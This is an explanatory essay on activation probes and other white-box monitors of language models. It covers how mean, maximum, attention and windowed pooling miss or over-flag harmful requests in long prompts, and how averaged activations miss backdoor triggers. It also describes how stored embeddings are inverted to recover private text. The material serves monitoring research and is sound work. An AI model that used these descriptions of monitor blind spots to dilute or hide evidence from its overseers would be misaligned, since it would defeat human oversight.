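If one token scores 10 and the other scores are standard normal noise, that token raises the mean by 1 standard error in a text of 100 tokens but by only 0.1 standard errors in a text of 10,000. The AUROC of a monitor that uses the mean therefore falls from 0.76 to 0.53, barely better than chance. A monitor that uses the maximum is hardly affected, because the largest of 100 noise scores is typically about 2.5 and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9, both well below 10.

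The opposite happens when the evidence is weak but present in every token. Suppose every token in a deceptive text scores 0.2 higher than it would in an honest one. The mean and the maximum then both rise by 0.2. For the mean, that is 2 standard errors with 100 tokens and 20 with 10,000. The maximum varies more from text to text, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for 100 tokens and 0.3 for 10,000, so the same rise is only about 0.5 standard deviations with 100 tokens and 0.7 with 10,000.

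Like voxels, tokens from the same text share some noise, and averaging does not remove it. If the noise in every pair of tokens had a correlation of 0.01, the mean's separation would be 1.4 with 100 tokens and could never exceed 2, however long the text.

Rolling means work well for evidence spread throughout a single passage. Suppose 40 consecutive tokens in a text of 10,000 each score one standard deviation higher than usual. The overall mean rises by only 0.4 standard errors. The highest score in the passage is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the noise mean, lower than the highest noise score in the rest of the text. But the average over a 40-token window that fits the passage is about 6.3 standard errors above the noise mean, and noise alone would rarely take any window above 4.

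Applying a nonlinear function to each token's score before averaging can also preserve a rare signal. Suppose the function outputs the amount by which a score exceeds 5, or zero if it does not. The incriminating token then contributes 5, and the others almost always contribute nothing. The chance that any of 10,000 noise tokens exceeds 5 is about 0.3%. The mean of these outputs is still nearly perfect evidence, but it shrinks from 0.05 in a text of 100 tokens to 0.0005 in a text of 10,000. A monitor whose alarm threshold was set to 0.01 using short texts would miss the signal in long ones.

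McKenzie and colleagues found a small-scale case of dilution among the difficult examples they wrote by hand. One was a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary, followed by a request for instructions on how to harass people in the street. The harmless opening lowered the probe's score.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered dilution on a much larger scale in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their results informed the probes that Google DeepMind, where they work, now uses to detect misuse of Gemini. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from about halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because such requests closely resemble legitimate questions about computer security.

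The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, and the researchers also set each probe's alarm threshold on short prompts. In setting it, they gave ordinary false alarms ten times as much weight as missed attacks, since attacks are very rare. They then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Most of each long prompt was computer code, and in the attacks a short harmful request appeared at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. The table shows the errors of several probes:

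| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean failed almost completely on long attacks, as the dilution calculation predicts. Attention pooling can give most of the weight to the harmful words, but their share still shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose q·x is 6 for one important token and 0 for all the others. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the important token has a weight of e⁶, or about 403, and each of the others has a weight of 1. The important token gets 80% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, 4% in a text of 10,000, and less than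 0.05% in a text of 900,000. Training on short prompts does not require the probe to learn a larger gap between the q·x values.

Using the maximum caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 44% of harmless long prompts. The false alarms also result from the length of the prompts. In the simple noise model, a threshold of 3.72 gives false alarms on 1% of harmless texts of 100 tokens. A text of 10,000 tokens has 100 times as many chances to exceed that threshold, which raises the rate to 63%. With a fixed threshold, therefore, the mean misses attacks in long texts, while the maximum raises false alarms on harmless ones.

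The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests applies attention within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. A harmful token therefore shares the attention weight with nine other tokens instead of nearly a million. In the example above, it would get 98% of the weight within its window, whatever the length of the prompt. Longer prompts still have more windows, so false alarms remain a risk, but the windowed average varies less than single tokens do.

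Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about equally well, which shows that attention can handle long inputs if it is trained on them. However, the activations were too large for the training processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. For a company that retrains its monitors whenever it updates a model, a better pooling rule may be more practical.

The linear probe may not have been a strong baseline. On public classification tasks, its median AUROC was 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for logistic-regression probes from earlier work. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Poor training could explain some of the linear probe's errors on short prompts, but it is unlikely to explain the jump from 14% to 99% on longer ones.

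Prompted language models can also miss attacks in long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%. The language models did better than the selected probe on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to hide the request in a story, where Flash missed 21% and the probe missed 42%. When the probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash, the combined error was lower than either monitor's alone, although the margins of error were wide.

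### Why studies disagree about the best pooling

For short texts, the best method is less clear, and several studies from 2026 seem to contradict one another. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) found that the mean worked better than any single token, including the last. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) found that either the last token or the maximum worked best, depending on the task. Bajwa and Poesio found that learned attention did worse than the plain mean on high-stakes conversations, although McKenzie and colleagues had chosen attention for the same purpose.

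Wang and colleagues used averaged activations to compare a language model's representations with a vision model's, rather than to detect anything. They asked the language model, Qwen3-14B, to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions, and recorded its activations as it wrote 128 tokens about each. They then measured whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that the vision model also represented as similar. Agreement improved as they averaged over more of the generated tokens, probably because different parts of the answer described different aspects of the scene. The improvement disappeared when they shuffled the pairing of captions and images, so averaging does not automatically raise the measure.

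Averaging did not help with prompt tokens, where the mean was only about as good as the later tokens. The first words of a prompt have few earlier tokens to draw on, so they dilute the average. With the mean, agreement was 0.184 for prompt tokens and 0.410 for generated ones. This result supports averaging over a model's own output to summarize that output's meaning, but it provides little evidence about which pooling method would catch a rare harmful request in a user's prompt.

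Hazenoot and colleagues classified single sentences from company reports and news articles by whether they concerned the environment, social issues or corporate governance. Using the last token's activation worked best for the environment, and taking the maximum across tokens worked best for the other two. One word can identify a sentence's topic, which favours the maximum, and a sentence is short enough for the last token's activation to summarise it.

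The mean did best on another task in the same study. The researchers built paragraphs of ten sentences, some of them about the target topic, and checked whether the score rose with the number of such sentences. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93 for the mean, depending on the model and topic, and between 0.61 and 0.89 for the pooling method that had worked best at classification. This is expected, because each additional sentence on the topic raises the mean, while the maximum may barely change after the first. The best pooling method can therefore depend on whether the goal is to detect something in a text or to measure how much of it there is.

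The position of the evidence also mattered in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments. They studied sycophancy using replies in which the model either repeats a user's false belief or corrects it. The replies follow a fixed template until the last few words. The best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.879 on new material, and the two mean-pooled probes ranked last. An attention probe was competitive because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that gave the answer.

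In high-stakes conversations, the evidence is spread through the text, and every method that used all the tokens beat using only the last one. On a test set of 2,984 real conversations, the mean scored 0.774 and attention 0.755, but each figure has a margin of error of almost 0.02, about as large as the gap between them. On held-out examples like those used for training, attention was slightly ahead, at 0.996 against 0.993. Attention may have scored lower on the real conversations because the probe learned which tokens to weight in single-message training prompts, then weighted less useful tokens in longer conversations.

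McKenzie and colleagues found only a small advantage for attention over the mean, and their mean probe was the strongest with few training examples. Bajwa and Poesio used a subset of the same training data, with 1,500 examples per class, and a much smaller model. They also excluded the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of each message, which had made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the average. These changes could easily reverse a small difference, so the two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest.

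The ranking of probes can also depend on the metric. Sarfati and colleagues found that attention probes were good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones but consistently overestimated the chance that a forecast was correct. Covariance probes ranked forecasts equally well and gave much more accurate probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal this difference.

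### Choosing a layer

Most of these monitors also discard information by reading only one layer. In a typical language model, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the activation at a layer is the total so far. Activations at neighbouring layers are therefore usually similar. But later layers can add new information or partly cancel what earlier ones contributed, so a probe may find a property at one layer that is hard to detect at another.

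Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and keep the layer that does best on held-out training examples. The chosen layer varies considerably. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used layer 22 of the same model. Sarfati and colleagues found that layers 19 to 24 of 36 worked best. In one 32-layer model, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high-stakes conversations. They suggest that a property appears in later layers if the model has to combine more information to represent it.

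This method of selection works poorly when the training examples are too easy. In the deception experiment, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on held-out examples of the same kind. Differences this small are a poor guide to which layer would work best on other kinds of deception, and the chosen layer's accuracy fell sharply on the role-playing scenarios.

A layer that works well for one question may also work poorly for a closely related one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted errors into the early steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them from the activations of five models. The best layer was 39% of the way through one model and 64% through another. At their best layers, the probes detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but their scores predicted whether an error would make the final answer wrong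 at close to chance. The researchers trained the probes only to detect errors, so a probe trained on final answers might predict this better. For example, Sarfati and colleagues' probes for correct forecasts reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model had written any reasoning.

Combining layers avoids having to choose one and can add information, but as with voxels, the gain depends on how much noise the layers share, so a neighbouring layer that is nearly a copy adds almost nothing. If probes at two layers each separate deceptive from honest texts by one standard deviation, and their noise has a correlation of ρ = 0.9, averaging their scores raises the separation only to 1.03 standard deviations.

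A second layer can be much more useful if it shares the noise but not the signal. Suppose deception shifts the score at layer 20 by one standard deviation and has no effect at layer 10. A probe on layer 10 alone would be at chance. But with a correlation of 0.9, subtracting 0.9 times the layer-10 score from the layer-20 score removes most of the noise, and the separation becomes:

1 / √(1 − ρ²) = 2.3

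The AUROC rises from 0.76 to about 0.95. A probe on one layer can't make this correction, and neither can a simple average of the layers, because it would mix the signal with a layer that has none.

Experiments that combine activations from several layers have found modest gains or none. When Wang and colleagues averaged activations over all the layers of Qwen3-14B, the average worked about as well as the best single layer. Hazenoot and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer except the earliest and used a second classifier to combine the scores. This came within 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points of the accuracy of models fine-tuned for the task, but that comparison does not measure how much the extra layers helped.

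Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, come closer to a direct comparison. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector and describe each text by the angles between its vector and those of several hundred reference texts. A linear probe takes these angles as input. Its AUROC was 0.818 for predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, compared with 0.779 for an ordinary probe on one layer. It did slightly worse than the ordinary probe at detecting unsafe responses, scoring 0.949 against 0.965 on one dataset and 0.875 against 0.886 on the other. The number of layers is not the only difference between the probes, because replacing activations with angles also discards information.

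A probe trained on the angles from one model can run on another without new labels. Models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, but the number of reference texts stays the same, so the probe always reads the same number of angles. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probe's advantage over chance, although some transfers failed.

Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare their Gemini probes with probes that read every layer. Computing the scores would take little extra work. Reading all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B with attention pooling would take about 1.3 million operations per token, less than a ten-thousandth of what a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs. Storing the activations for training is harder, because at two bytes per number, a million tokens take up about 16 gigabytes for one layer and 1.3 terabytes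 for all 80.

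## How much a summary of a whole layer gives away

A developer who cannot store every activation can store one average per text, which discards much less information than one might expect. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens in Llama-3.3-70B, this cuts the record of one layer from about 16 megabytes to 16 kilobytes. Keeping only an average over many texts, or a single number such as the length of the activation vector, saves even more space.

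### Recovering a text from one vector

The best evidence comes from embeddings, which search systems use to find texts with similar meanings. Many embedding models average a network's final activations over all the tokens in a text into one vector. Companies store these vectors, sometimes without the original texts, assuming that nobody can turn them back into words.

Averaging fixed word vectors discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding. In a modern network, each activation also depends on other tokens in the text, so the two averages differ.

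Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered short texts with a method called Vec2Text:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings guesses a text from the target embedding.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model.
3. A second language model receives the target embedding, the embedding of the guess, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a corrected text.
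4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times, keeping the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target.

In one example, the first guess at a sentence about a German glass artist had the right name but the wrong birth date and town. The fourth correction matched the original exactly. With several candidates per round, the method recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word. Most of this success came from re-embedding each guess. A simpler version with one candidate per round recovered 52% of the texts exactly after 50 rounds, but only 4% when the second model did not see the embedding of the guess.

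Morris and colleagues also tested their method on clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. The method recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names.

### Why a few hundred numbers are enough

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give an upper limit on the number of tokens L that a vector can store:

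L ≤ (d × b) / log₂V

Here d is the number of dimensions, b the number of bits per dimension, and V the vocabulary size. GTR-base, one of the embedding models that Morris and colleagues attacked, produces 768 numbers, which hold 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so 32 tokens need no more than 480 bits. Even one bit per dimension would be enough, and real text needs fewer bits because it is partly predictable.

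Kuratov and colleagues tested how much of this capacity a language model can use. For each text, they adjusted a vector until a model with fixed weights could reproduce the text from it. With Llama-3.2-1B, the formula gives a limit of about 1,931 tokens per vector, but they could store at most 512. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens from a book but 792 tokens of random words, which are harder to predict. These vectors were made for storage, so they don't show how much an ordinary activation contains.

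For ordinary activations, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost always produce different final activations at the last token. Averaging has a null space, meaning that some differences between activations cancel out. But there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and the activations of two prompts are very unlikely to differ by a pattern that cancels exactly.

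The proof does not establish how different the vectors are. If they differ only in the eighth decimal place, rounding could make them identical. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered exact prompts, but they used the activations at every position. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one produces the recorded activation, then does the same for each later token. They leave efficient recovery from only the last activation to future work.

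### Longer texts, noise and limited access

Recovering a text exactly from its embedding becomes much harder as the text gets longer. With an OpenAI embedding model, Morris and colleagues recovered 61% of texts averaging 32 tokens but only 8% of those averaging 81. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which reproduced their study, also found that models trained to invert embeddings are sensitive to text length.

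Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, tested a case closer to monitoring. They used the last token's activation from ordinary language models, which are trained to predict the next token, not to summarise text. A small trained network converted this activation into input for a second language model, which tried to reconstruct the text. They recovered about half the tokens of 16-token passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score for overlapping words fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64, but the reconstructions preserved the topic much better. One correctly described a list of submissions for the foreign-language Oscar, but gave the 80th Academy Awards instead of the 37th and 14 films instead of 18.

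This loss depends on a text's content as well as its length. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that embeddings crowd together mainly when the content within each text varies. Suppose each sentence has a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. Two sentences are then typically 1.41 apart, while two averages of ten different sentences are typically 0.45 apart. If each text instead repeats one sentence ten times, the averages stay 1.41 apart.

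Morris and colleagues tested random noise as a defence. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every dimension hardly affected search but reduced the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. Noise of 0.1 made search useless. However, they had trained Vec2Text only on clean embeddings, so the defence may look stronger than it is.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, used a method that needs no training for each new embedding model. A language model proposes likely next tokens, and the method keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. A correction model, trained once, then improves the wording. Noise of 0.01 had almost no effect, probably because the method only compares candidates. If embeddings have length 1, this noise changes the dot product of a candidate and the target by only about 0.01, so the best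 candidates usually still rank highest. Search relies on the same comparison, so noise strong enough to disrupt one will tend to disrupt the other. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) instead trains a network to remove the noise first.

Zhang and colleagues' method recovers fewer exact words than Vec2Text. On 32-token passages, its token-overlap score was between 50 and 60 out of 100, while Vec2Text had scored above 95 on texts of that length. They also reconstructed company emails without the correction step, and GPT-4 rated 82% to 92% of the reconstructions as leaking information about the original. This test was lenient, since a reconstruction counted if it leaked any information at all.

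Attackers also now need less leaked data. *ALGEN* (2025) works with a few leaked samples, while earlier attacks used 100,000 to 5 million. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) notes that every published attack it reviews requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. That requirement does little to protect averages from an open-weight model, because anyone can run the model.

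A newer embedding model can reveal more of its input text than an older one. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran Vec2Text with only five correction steps on texts of 60 to 80 characters. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalization. The figures for the older GTR-base were 14.8% and 11.1%. Repetitive phrasing may have made the health instructions easier to recover. Developers who store averaged activations of short messages should therefore protect them as carefully as the messages.

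### Average differences between two models

Averaging over many texts removes what is particular to each one, but it can reveal what a model does on all of them. This is useful for studying fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. For the token at position j, the average difference is:

δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation at j − original activation at j)

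Suppose fine-tuning shifts activations along some direction by 0.05 on average, and the shift varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1. The average shift can't be detected from one text. Over 10,000 texts, the standard error of the average falls to 0.01, so the average shift is five standard errors from zero.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such shifts in models fine-tuned on a single subject. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the differences in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. This reduced the effect of fine-tuning to five vectors.

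The study used two main methods to interpret the average difference vectors. One inserts a vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and records which words it produces. The other adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it writes. One model had learned to prefer cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers. With this model, the first method produced "cat" and "kitty", and the second put a cat into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

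Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and the others had learned behaviours such as giving harmful advice or hiding a secret word. An AI agent received the results from the activation differences and could send up to five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the activation differences, the best agent identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

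The shift seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake baking all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along δ with the original model's value, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two.

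The researchers caution that such models are artificial. When they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grades fell below the level for identifying the broad aim. Mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied 61 small models that had harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed a quirk about equally often, but some versions' quirks were still much easier to detect from the activations than others. Detection was often harder when the model had learned the quirk during a realistic stage of general training, and generally much harder when it had learned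 the quirk from another model's answers.

Later methods may recover some of what the average difference misses. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output scores instead of their activations. It detected training aims hidden among ordinary data where an earlier method had failed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns differences on neutral prompts into plain-language descriptions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

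### The length of an activation

The norm, or length, of an activation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It discards the direction, so (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same norm. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven language models. Probes given only the norm stayed near chance, while those given only the direction did about as well as those given the full activation.

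If an activation has norm 10 and a new feature of strength 1 is added at right angles to it, the norm rises only to √101, or about 10.05. A probe along the feature's direction measures a change from 0 to 1. If one feature replaces another of equal strength, the norm may not change at all.

The norm is more useful when many features become active together. Twenty-five new perpendicular features of strength 1 would raise it from 10 to 11.2. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports such a rise when models are reasoning. In the Qwen-3 models, both the norm and the activity of features linked to reasoning peaked in the last quarter of the layers.

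Averaging norms across a text can also hide changes in most of its tokens, because language models often have a few tokens with extremely large activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that these activations keep almost the same norm and direction whatever the input. If one token has a norm of 1,000 and 99 others have a norm of 10, the average is 19.9. A 10% rise in the norms of all 99 ordinary tokens raises that average by only 5% and the average squared norm by 0.2%.

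### Similarity indices

A similarity index reduces the comparison of two whole layers to one number. A popular choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *MIPIC* (2026) defines in its general form. The linear version starts with two tables of activations, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the analyst calculates:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

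Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result is 1 if both layers arrange the inputs the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the two sets of activations are uncorrelated.

Suppose the layers contain only two features, and these are uncorrelated. If the features have variances u₁ and u₂ in one layer and v₁ and v₂ in the other, the formula becomes:

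CKA = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (√(u₁² + u₂²) √(v₁² + v₂²))

Suppose model A has two features, with variances of 10 and 1. Model B has only the first feature, with a variance of 10, and model C has only the second, with a variance of 1. The CKA of A and B is 0.995, and that of A and C is 0.10. Model A could therefore lose the second feature and still score 0.995 against its earlier self. If both features had a variance of 1 in model A, its score with either B or C would be 0.71.

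*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, which is why high-variance components dominate the score. Another similarity index depends on the variance itself.

Features that matter equally can easily differ tenfold in how much of a layer's variance they account for. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to classify inputs by two features, one a simple linear property of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network classified new inputs perfectly by both, but the linear feature accounted for over half the variance in its last hidden layer and the nonlinear feature for about 5%.

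Lampinen and colleagues then compared networks using representational similarity analysis, a method related to CKA. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks that had learned only easy tasks. The similarity of two networks' activations was therefore a poor indicator of whether they computed the same thing.

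The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found that a feature's variance also depends on how common it is in the data and when the network learns it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between its variance and the easy feature's. Complexity also matters because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that produce different activations.

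CKA can also be high when two layers have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the ordinary estimate rises when the number of units greatly exceeds the number of inputs, even for random data. For two sets of independent noise with 4,000 units each, the expected score is roughly 0.98 with 100 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000. With few inputs and many random units, every input is about equally far from every other in both sets, so the two sets look similar. A corrected estimate removes this bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) also corrects for recording only some of the neurons.

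CKA can also fall without any loss of information. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can reduce the CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that rescaled or duplicated features also affect it. If model A contained ten copies of its second feature, that feature's total variance would be 10, and the CKA between A and B would fall from 0.995 to 0.71.

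### What a monitor can infer from a change

If the same text goes through two versions of a model and any of these summaries changes by more than rounding error, the activations must have changed. An unchanged summary is weaker evidence that the activations stayed the same, and how much weaker depends on the summary.

With one averaged vector per text, an exact match almost certainly means that the activations came from the same text, but a close match is evidence only of a similar topic and wording. In the example of the German artist, a version with the wrong day of birth and a garbled town had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. A monitor for changed digits or names should therefore not rely on the distance between embeddings.

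A readable average difference between two models is good evidence of narrow training, provided that the same analysis finds nothing in models without such training. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models feature by feature, includes such a check. An average difference close to zero rules out a large constant shift at the layers and on the kinds of text examined, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor. In the earlier example, a trigger that appeared in one of the 10,000 texts and shifted that text's activation by 10 would move the average by 0.001, a tenth of a standard error.

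A change in the norm is a reason for a monitor to look more closely, but it does not identify the cause, and an unchanged norm reveals almost nothing about which features are active. A high CKA, corrected for the number of inputs, indicates that the features with the most variance kept their arrangement. The model may still have lost a weaker feature that matters for safety, so the monitor should test for it directly, for example with a probe.

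Developers can measure these blind spots by training a copy of the model to have the behaviour that worries them and checking whether the summary changes. The results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the copy should acquire the behaviour as a real model would, because quick fine-tuning may make the test too easy.

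## What access to individual features adds

Developers can test a summary for blind spots only if they know which behaviour to look for, and probes have the same limitation. A probe trained on examples of deception gives a score for deception, which would not reveal that the model also represented the situation as a safety test. A record of individual features might, because a feature can represent a property that nobody named in advance. This is the strongest argument for reading features one by one, but it depends on whether researchers can find the right ones.

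### Why a single neuron is ambiguous

The simplest way to read an activation in detail would be to look at its individual numbers, which researchers often call neurons by analogy with the brain. Superposition makes these hard to interpret, because each neuron responds to many features. Take the earlier example of three features 120° apart, in a layer of two neurons:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

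If the first neuron reads −0.5, either B or C could be active. The second neuron's activation distinguishes them, but only if one feature is active at a time. When all three are equally active, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as when none is active.

Features interfere less with each other in larger layers. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 features are active with a strength of 1, their combined interference with any other feature has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so an inactive feature almost never looks active. With 1,000 active features, the standard deviation rises to 0.49, and about 700 of the inactive features in a set of 32,768 would appear to have a strength of 1 or more. Recovering features therefore requires that few are active at once. Compressed sensing has the same requirement, but here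 researchers must also discover the features' directions.

### Rewriting an activation as a list of features

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from a large collection of activations. It computes a score for each of m possible features from an activation x, then rebuilds x from the scores:

z = φ(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, b and c are learned constants, and φ sets most of the scores to zero. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses dictionaries with about 32,000 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, and 16,000 for the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma model, with about 100 active at a time.

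The training loss in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the scores:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The penalty keeps the list of active features short, but it also lowers their scores. Suppose only one feature is present, with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a. The loss for a score of z is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a score of 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 gets a score of 0. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest scores, which avoids the shrinkage but still removes weak features.

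The reconstruction error is the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with an average of 128 active per token. The squared error was 16% of the squared length of the activations. A feature that supplied 1% of the squared length could be missing entirely without raising this error much.

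Even a small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the features are correct. Any two non-parallel directions can reconstruct every point in a plane, so many dictionaries with the wrong features can also have a low error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

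### What a dictionary can add to a probe

A dictionary computes its feature scores z from the activation x, so by the data processing inequality they carry no more information about any property than x does, and usually less because of the reconstruction error. A linear probe on the full activation already has access to every feature direction. If its weights w lie along the direction for French text, for example, it measures how strongly that feature is present.

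The dictionary might provide a better starting point when there are few examples. Suppose a property shifts activations by two standard deviations along one direction, and all 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's activations have independent noise. A simple probe uses the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples as its weights. With 20 examples of each, the noise in those averages outweighs the signal, and the probe's AUROC is only 0.56. If the dictionary contains the right feature, an analyst can instead pick the feature whose average score differs most between the two groups. This will usually be the right feature, which has an AUROC of 0.92.

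This calculation overstates the dictionary's advantage. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a well-regularised probe can use this to learn from fewer examples. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the property or split it across several features.

Individual features can also be labeled. Researchers usually ask a language model to describe what a feature's strongest examples have in common, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides an open-source system for doing this at scale. An analyst can then search the labels for a concept instead of training a probe for it. But the labels can be wrong. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

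The dictionary also allows pooling by feature, for example by recording the highest score each feature reaches in a text. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 keeps its full score, whereas averaging would dilute it. An ordinary probe can also preserve a rare signal if its token scores are pooled by maximum, but only for a property someone has already chosen. With a record of feature maxima, an analyst can look for other properties later.

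Taking each neuron's maximum across tokens is a poor substitute for taking each feature's maximum. In the two-neuron example, suppose B is active at one token and C at another. The neurons' maxima are −0.5 and 0.87, the same as if B had appeared alone. The features' maxima would show both B and C.

### Comparisons with ordinary probes

The most extensive test of these benefits had largely negative results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. They mainly used the last token's activation from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on their values.

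One study compared two imaginary researchers. The first could choose among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and the second could also use dictionary probes. For each of 113 tasks, both picked the method that did best on validation data and were scored on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the second researcher picked a dictionary probe for 14 tasks but scored slightly worse on average than the first.

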